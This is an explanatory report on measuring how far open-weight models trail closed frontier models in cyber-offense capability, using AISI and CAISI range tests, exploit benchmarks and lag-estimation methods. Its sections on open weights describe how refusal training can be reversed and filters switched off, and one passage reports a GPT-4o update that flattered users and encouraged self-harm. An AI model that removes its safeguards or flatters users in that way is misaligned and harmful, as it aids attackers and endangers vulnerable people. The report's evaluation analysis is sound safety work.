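# Closed Frontier or Best Open-Weight Model: Choosing the Offensive Baseline in AI Offense-Defense Comparisons

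## The two baselines and the comparison they enter

An offense-defense comparison compares what attackers could do with AI with what defenders have done to protect themselves. The estimate of what attackers could do can depend heavily on which model is tested. In a July 2026 test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had several models attack a simulated corporate network along a 32-step path. The leading closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service the developer controls, reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, reached step 17. Both figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

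The offensive baseline is the score an analyst uses to represent what attackers can do. Two analysts who agree on every measurement can still choose different baselines. A network owner who uses 28.5 has to plan for an intruder who nearly completes the attack, while one who uses 17 can plan for an intruder who stalls a little past halfway, and might reasonably spend some of the security budget elsewhere.

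### What goes into each side

For the attackers' side, analysts usually rely on dangerous-capability tests, which evaluate skills that could cause serious harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes question sets and small hacking puzzles that software can grade, longer written tasks such as drafting a laboratory protocol, and agent tasks, in which a model works on its own through a simulated environment. The 32-step network, which security people call a cyber range, is an agent task. AISI also runs uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps the people who use it. These arguably come closest to what a defender wants to know, since many attackers will be people using a model. The July figures, though, are for models working alone.

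The defenders' side is mostly a matter of uptake. In December 2026, after AISI published results from a harder network test, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, monitor continuously for intruders, take unpatchable old systems offline, move to passkeys and keep tested backups. He conceded that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. By his account, the tools already exist but the need to use them has become more urgent. Figures for defence therefore tend to give the share of organisations that have adopted a measure, or the number of days they take to do so.

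The offensive and defensive measures use different units, so analysts can't subtract the share of firms with passkeys from a number of steps on a simulated network. They can instead ask whether attackers' abilities grow faster than protection spreads. The choice of baseline matters a lot for this comparison because closed models have so far reached each level of skill first, with open-weight models following some months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats that delay as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders will look slower if analysts count from the closed model's release than if they count from the open-weight model's release.

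Some errors in the attackers' column would remain even if everyone agreed on a baseline. A score on a cyber range depends on which defences the testers built in. The July network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models also solved its December range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no planted route. But nobody was responding to the intrusion, and Haigh cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Scores may also understate what attackers can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) includes AISI's remark that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all improve the results.

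### Weights, open and closed

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it ends up with after training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A model is closed when its developer keeps the weights private and sells or grants access through an interface. It is open-weight when anyone can download, run and modify it. "Open-source" is a stricter label that also requires the developer to release the code and the training data or process. People often use "open-weight" and "open-source" loosely, but the difference hardly matters for a question about attackers, because they can run and alter a model without seeing how it was trained.

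AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models. An organisation can host one privately, so that no data goes back to the provider. It can adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for computing. The provider can't change or retire the model while the organisation depends on it. Some safety research needs direct access to weights, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team. AISI's earlier post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, also credits open weights with allowing widespread red-teaming (outsiders probing a model for faults) and reducing market concentration. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system near the frontier, the highest level of capability measured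 so far.

Several of these benefits go to defenders. A hospital that can't send its code to an outside company can still use a downloaded model to look for vulnerabilities in it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, makes a similar argument for its own releases and mentions older systems that get little attention, according to The Indian Express in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company has an obvious interest in the argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. A comparison that counts open-weight models only as attackers' tools omits their value to defenders.

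### What publication takes away

Developers protect their models at two levels. Model-level safeguards are built into the parameters. Developers mainly train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they can also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. System-level safeguards surround a hosted model and include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, identity checks and account bans. Companies with closed models use both levels so that one layer catches what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls this defence-in-depth.

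Publishing the weights damages some of these layers much more than others.

| Protection | While the developer hosts the model | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works, though users can sometimes talk their way round it | Stays in the file, but a user can often reverse it easily |
| Filtering of training data | Works | Stays in the file and resists tampering better than later additions do |
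| Classifiers on requests and answers | Run on every request the developer chooses to screen | Users can switch them off |
| Monitoring, identity checks, account bans | Apply to every customer | Don't reach copies on private machines |
| Repairs after someone finds a weakness | Reach all users at once | Reach only users who choose to take a new version |
| Withdrawal | Ends access | Slows new downloads; existing copies keep working |

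A developer can still ship a content filter with the weights. AISI thinks this is useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies that want to build a product on the model. But a determined attacker will run the model without the filter, so the safeguards they have to overcome are refusal training and data filtering.

A developer cannot take back open weights once people have downloaded them, and Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Removing the file from the site would have made the model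 harder to get, but existing copies would have kept working and their owners could have shared them.

The open-weight offensive baseline can therefore only rise. If a hosted model turns out to help criminals, its developer can tighten the controls to make it less useful to them. A downloaded model remains at least as useful to them as it was at release, and becomes more useful whenever somebody finds a better way to run it.

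### Which closed model, and which open one

"The strongest closed model" has at least three possible meanings. It can mean the strongest model that any customer can use, with all of its safeguards running. It can mean what the developer offers to approved users, who may get abilities that the developer withholds from the public. Or it can mean the strongest model a company has, released or not.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the public and restricted readings can differ in what they offer a would-be attacker. AISI tested it in December with the cyber safeguards off, and says the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public deployment. OpenAI said that the public version has stricter limits and that access to its cybersecurity functions requires separate verification, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN in *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу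 кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which drew on The Guardian's reporting.

The record also includes results from unreleased models. In the appendix to its trends report, AISI notes that developers sometimes give it access to a model before public release, or with safeguards that differ from the public ones. Readers who see a score next to a familiar product name can easily assume that it describes the public version.

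Each reading also implies a different attacker. For the public version, the attacker is anyone with an account, who may get more out of the model by bypassing its safeguards. For the restricted version, it is an approved user who abuses their access or someone who has stolen credentials. Almost no one can reach an unreleased model except insiders and people who steal its weights. The model's scores don't measure how often any of these attackers succeed.

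"The strongest open-weight model" can mean either the model as its developer published it or the model after an attacker has worked on it. The attacker might remove its refusals, or fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset, which can add skills as well as remove refusals. The attacker might also only build better software around the model. Testers usually do less than a motivated attacker could. AISI, for example, says its 2026 tests of two open-weight models probably underestimate their maximum capability slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

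Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides a numerical example, though the figures are the company's own and nobody has checked them independently. Moonshot cut cyber-related data from the training because, it said, it did not want its open weights to advance the limit of AI hacking ability. On its in-house test of exploiting software flaws, the resulting model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version without the cuts solved 90.5%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The 81% is the as-published reading. The company's figures don't establish the modified reading, since an attacker who fine-tunes the model on hacking material might recover some or all of the missing 9.5 points, or even exceed 90.5%. The 90.5% version is itself an unreleased internal model, so developers of open-weight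 models have those too.

Which open-weight model is strongest also depends on the test and the date. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same exploit test, which would make it the open-weight baseline for exploitation instead of K3.1 Pro. On the cyber index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the top open-weight model is GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

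Open-weight models can be hard to date because companies often announce them before they publish the weights. When Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the model was available through the company's apps and API, and the weights were due by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Until the weights are out, such a model is closed in every respect that matters to a defender, because the company can monitor its users, ban them or cancel the release.

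The same thing happened with the July contrast. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. The release did follow, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. On the day of publication, the best model an attacker could download was GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, which reached step 11. The testers had run the American models without their system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but the public versions have those safeguards switched on. The 28.5 therefore came from a version that ordinary customers couldn't buy, and the 17 from a model that nobody outside Moonshot had yet been able to modify.

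## How a score gap becomes a lag in months

If one model reaches step 28.5 and another reaches step 17, the scores alone don't show how long the second will take to catch up. To estimate that, analysts convert the gap into a delay in months, or lag. They can find an older closed model with the same score as the trailing model, compare the dates when each group first passed a fixed score, or measure the distance between the two groups' trend lines. They can also combine many tests into one ability score and apply any of these methods to it. Estimates for one Chinese model ranged from two to eight months.

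### Matching an open model to an older closed one

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) writes this method as gap = D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. The scores come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level.

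The strongest closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points above GLM-5.2, but that gap doesn't enter the calculation. The lag would still be 3.4 months if Fable 5 had scored 70. The lag measures how old GLM-5.2's level of skill is, so an analyst who also wants to know how far ahead the closed frontier has moved needs the score gap.

The method only works if the old and new models were scored on the same test. yaroslavvb applies one version of the index to every date, but its benchmarks are hard for today's models, so the models of 2023 score close together near the bottom, in a noisy order. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all historical models on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. The problem matters less for recent lags, where the matched models are only months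 apart.

The lag also depends on the choice of index. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeats the calculation with an Epoch AI index and gets a noticeably different graph, in which recent lags don't collapse as they do on the Artificial Analysis scores. Raschka's blog post *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest count by matching. On 3 December 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

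### Timing the first crossing

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by people who run the coding benchmark WeirdML, measures lag at fixed score thresholds instead of comparing pairs of models. It sets thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds that DeepSeek R1 passed on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. If the same two models set the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counts once.

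The analysis collects about 110 such gaps. Open-weight models trail by roughly 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions the public can't see, and by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. The gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

This method tends to give longer lags than matching does. A strong new open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, including low ones that closed models passed long ago, and each can enter the data. One reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could account for a ten-month gap when it wasn't ten months behind. The reply was that K2.5 had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months, and that the method counts gaps by when they close. Matching would have used only the highest level K2.5 reached.

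The measured lag is also accurate only if testers ran every important model, which they rarely do. The analysts therefore asked, at each threshold, whether an untested model would probably have reached it sooner, and dropped the data point if so. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements first, and the analysts overruled some of them, always to keep a point that Opus would have dropped. The estimate of 8 to 10 months depends on these decisions, and the analysts published their reasons with the data.

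### The distance between two trend lines

Analysts can also plot the best closed and best open-weight scores against time and fit a line to each. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, and the vertical distance is the score gap on a given day. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found a lag of about 4.4 months this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that scores models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time. Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy.

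In Mozilla's fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Because the slopes differ, the lag depends on the direction of measurement. If today's best open-weight model is at the level the closed line reached 4.4 months ago, the lag looking back is 4.4 months. Closed models have since gained 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling, which open-weight models would cover in about 3.1 months at their faster rate, so the lag looking forward is about 3.1 months. If both trends held, the lines would cross in about eleven months.

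Extrapolations like this have a poor record. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lags on the Artificial Analysis index and extended it to predict that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The forecast wasn't entirely serious, but by Raschka's count Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on that date, which is a large miss even if the two used different scores.

### One ability score from many tests

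A model can be close to the frontier in mathematics and far from it in hacking. To get one figure, CAISI borrows from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from exam design that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of each question from who answered what correctly. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. It uses the one-parameter version:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

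Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the probability that the model solves the task. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The software searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole table of successes and failures.

The formula is easier to use in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The difficulty δ cancels out, so a single difference in ability can describe the gap on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. A difference of Δ points therefore multiplies them by 10^(Δ/400), which is about three for 200 points.

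In CAISI's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times lower, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. Dividing 4 by 14 gives V4 Pro odds of about 0.29 to 1, which is a success rate of about 22%. The gap in percentage points depends on the task. V4 Pro would succeed about 88% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, and about 7% of the time on one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

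A 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 20% chance of success to about 71%. A caption in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* wrongly describes it as a tenfold jump in probability, which would raise 20% to an impossible 200%.

The effect of the gap also depends on the attack. Someone who can retry freely would need about seven independent attempts at 22% to do as well as one attempt at 80%. That's a small obstacle if the attempts take few resources and nobody notices them. But an attack that requires five such tasks in a row, without retries, would succeed about 33% of the time with the stronger model and about once in 2,000 attempts with the weaker one. Real attacks fall somewhere between these cases, which is one reason to be careful about inferring danger from an ability score.

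The method also has statistical problems. According to *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the standard estimation tools were made for human exams, where many people answer relatively few questions. AI benchmarks have few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. A single ability scale may also be too simple. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI.

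### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* a week later. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To make sure that a faulty set-up wasn't lowering the scores, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

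It then used nine benchmarks in five fields. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with questions that are also not public, although some outside parties may have seen them.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
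|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a subset of tasks) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
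| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Ability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro keeps up with the American models in mathematics, where all the models score close to full marks and the tests can't show much of a gap. It falls well behind in hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning, but even there its odds are only four to five times lower than GPT-5.5's, while the ability scores imply 14 times lower. Some of this difference is expected, because a benchmark's percentage includes tasks that both models find easy and tasks that neither can do, which pull the two models' percentages together. The ability score also draws on more data, from 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

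To convert points to months, CAISI fitted trend lines to the strongest publicly released American and Chinese models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI found that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly that much. If GPT-5's score is near 800, the American frontier gained about 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 a month. At that rate, the margin of ±28 points on V4 Pro's score corresponds to only about two weeks, so sampling error can't explain why other evaluators arrived at very different lags.

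The table also shows why the matching method has to use the earliest closed model at a given level. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap closed model, scores close to V4 Pro, and OpenAI released it only five weeks earlier. An analyst who matched V4 Pro to the most recent closed model with a similar score would report a lag of five weeks.

CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini for its cost comparison because it was the only American model of similar ability and price. On tasks that both solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. A lag in months doesn't reflect this cost difference, which would matter to an attacker who pays for each attempt.

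CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight when fitting the ability scores, so cyber accounts for a fifth of the result. The eight-month figure is a reasonable summary of general ability, but a poor choice for someone who only needs to know about hacking.

### Two months, five months or eight

On some benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. On AISI's set of 70 narrow cyber tests, it scores between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so matching V4 Pro to the first closed model at or above its level gives a lag of about five months, compared with eight months using CAISI's aggregate.

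Test selection explains some of this. DeepSeek decided which results to publish after it knew, or could know, how its model had done, while CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance. Companies naturally present the tests that suit their products. Nothing in the comparison suggests that DeepSeek's figures are false, but they measure something narrower than CAISI's do.

Contamination probably explains some more. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model may partly remember them. Developers can also tune a model towards well-known tests without training on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that some mixture of the two lies behind the longer lags on private benchmarks. Held-out tests, which developers haven't seen, are the obvious remedy, and their results can differ a lot from a developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's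 coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored about 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60%.

But private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this by hosting the models itself. Some private tests are also less private for closed developers. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and ARC's questions pass through closed developers' servers during testing. If this exposure helped closed models, they would have passed score thresholds too early and the lag would look too long. The lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks could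 therefore be too high, although the analysts guess that the gap on real work is even larger, because closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

Test conditions also affect scores. CAISI allowed a million weighted tokens (units of text, adjusted for their type) for each PortBench and hacking task and half a million for each SWE-Bench Verified task. It says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token budgets. A model that solves problems reliably but uses many tokens will look worse on a tight budget. Prompts can matter just as much, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had written for it.

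A model's lag can depend on which ability is measured, even with one tester and one method. CAISI found GLM-5.2's general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, then a little over four months old. Using the general-ability lag would have overstated how many months the model trailed the closed frontier in hacking.

### Epoch AI's general index

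Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) also gives each model a single score. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, it uses a statistical model similar in spirit to IRT to combine around 40 benchmarks, but works with results on whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In October 2025 Epoch AI measured the horizontal distance between the closed and open-weight frontiers since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, which it rounded to three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap varied a lot over the period. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

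In May 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate for 1 January to 28 May, in which open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months and 8 points. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up.

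This rule is lenient toward open-weight models. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on point scores alone. Both rules are reasonable, but a defender who would rather prepare too early than too late has reason to prefer the looser one, since it implies that attackers catch up sooner.

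A new closed model can widen the score gap while the lag barely changes. The open-weight model K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro on the day of its release. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap to the newest closed model grew to 7.8 points, while K2.6's lag grew by only three days.

Epoch describes the May gap as slightly larger than the one in October, but this is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind. The two estimates use different rules and cover very different lengths of time, and four months is well inside October's interval. Epoch thinks the May figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the index only includes models with enough public results. In October it had warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because several recent open-weight models didn't have scores yet.

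Like CAISI's aggregate, the ECI measures general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry found a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's separate cyber index, and AISI found four to seven months on its own cyber tests.

### Biases that remain in every method

All of these lags measure how long open-weight models took to reach a level that closed models had already reached. A defender wants to know when someone will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed model, which nobody can measure yet. Averaging the gaps that have already closed doesn't solve this, because the levels that take longest to match are missing from the average until an open-weight model reaches them. *How far behind are open models?* addresses this by dating each gap to the open-weight model's release, which makes its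 figures comparable over time but doesn't make them forecasts.

First-crossing results also favour whichever side enters more models. Suppose ten closed models and three open-weight models all have the same true ability, and each has a one-in-ten chance of passing a threshold by luck. The chance that at least one closed model passes is about 65%, against 27% for the open-weight group. The closed group would usually appear to pass first, even though the models are equally capable. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it may lengthen the measured lag, since benchmarks typically include more closed models.

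The lag depends on which dates analysts use for both closed and open-weight models. Closed developers have working models before they release them, and sometimes never release their strongest ones. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Counting from the release gives a lag four months shorter than counting from the announcement, and OpenAI's staff had the model even earlier. Open-weight models can come out before their weights do. For Kimi K3, the planned gap was eleven days, based on dates from UK AISI and CAISI. These delays are getting longer, according to the analyst firm RedMonk, as reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but published Llama 3.1's 96 days after the announcement.

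Not everyone can run a published model, either. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for it lists at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). On the index in Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model that fits on one server is about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip is about 23 points below. A criminal group can rent the hardware to run the largest models, but a lag measured between hosted models still describes well-funded attackers better than someone with one good graphics card.

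CAISI's charts group models by country, which does not separate closed models from open ones. American companies also publish open weights, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking included results for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, gpt-oss scored 49.5%, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% and the closed Claude Opus 4 scored 46.9%. Using the best Chinese model as the open-weight baseline on that test would have set the baseline almost ten points too low.

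The mix-up has mattered less for general ability in recent years. *How far behind are open models?* finds basically the same lags since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, whether it counts all open-weight models or only Chinese ones. Before that, the Chinese-only lag was notably longer.

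## Measured gaps on cyber tests

Most published estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. These estimates come from tests that range from single puzzles to simulated break-ins that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An open-weight model can score close to the best closed models on the puzzles but far below them on the break-ins.

### AISI's short tasks and The Last Ones

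In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two candidates for the strongest open-weight model in cyber at their release, against older closed models. The test used 70 narrow tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen are for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and eight for an expert with more than ten years.

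GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. This was true at all four difficulty levels, although eight expert tasks are too few to be strong evidence. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models did worse on The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network that testers also used for Kimi K3. The network has about 20 machines across four subnets. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the closed frontier in cyber.

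AISI's headline lag of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on the short tasks and seven on the network. V4 Pro's lag on the network was at least seven months and probably longer, since a closed model that wasn't the best of its time had already outperformed it.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also can't tell from a model's progress whether it stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. The difference matters to defenders because better supporting software can help with planning but may not supply a missing skill.

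### Exploits for a browser engine

CAISI's tests give more weight to exploit development, the work of turning a known flaw into control over a machine. Its main test is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It can capture 16 flags as it progresses from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, to reading and writing memory at will, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The score is the share of flags the model captures.

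CAISI published these results for GLM-5.2 and three closed models in July. It had also used CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, to test V4 Pro.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Which closed model is best also depends on the test, since GPT-5.5 leads on puzzles and Mythos Preview leads on exploits. CAISI combined these two benchmarks with two older ones, Cybench and CVE-Bench, into a separate cyber ability score, again using item response theory. That score put GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6, which is consistent with GLM-5.2's results on AISI's short tasks.

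Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own earlier report gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. Neither report explains the 2.6-point difference, which is almost three times that margin and so probably reflects a change in the test set-up more than chance. Taking K3's score from the joint report and GLM-5.2's from CAISI's own would put K3 ahead by 10.6 points instead of 8.

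The gap is larger at the top of the scale than in the average score. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it on 20 on average. Zero successes in 41 independent tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, far below the closed models' 49%. K3 did collect flags for the earlier stages, which is much more useful to an attacker who has a human expert to complete the remaining stages than to one who doesn't.

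K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs, compared with six and seven for the most capable closed models. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the result shows little more than that an open-weight model can finish the test. UK AISI and CAISI take the result as evidence that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it initial access. They also warn that K3's overall cyber score is less certain than other models' scores because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

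### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said it had used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. If the company is right, the open frontier in hacking advanced within two months without a new base model.

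Outside testers have since given quite different estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the closed frontier. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. In October, Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind on its cyber index.

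This disagreement probably comes partly from the different benchmarks behind the two scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says the index combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. They include ExploitBench, AISI's short tasks and simulated networks, and ExploitGym, a set of 898 real vulnerabilities. Only one benchmark focuses explicitly on defence. CAISI's cyber score for GLM-5.2 used four benchmarks. An index with more hard exploits and long attacks will tend to show a longer lag if those tasks are the hardest for open-weight models.

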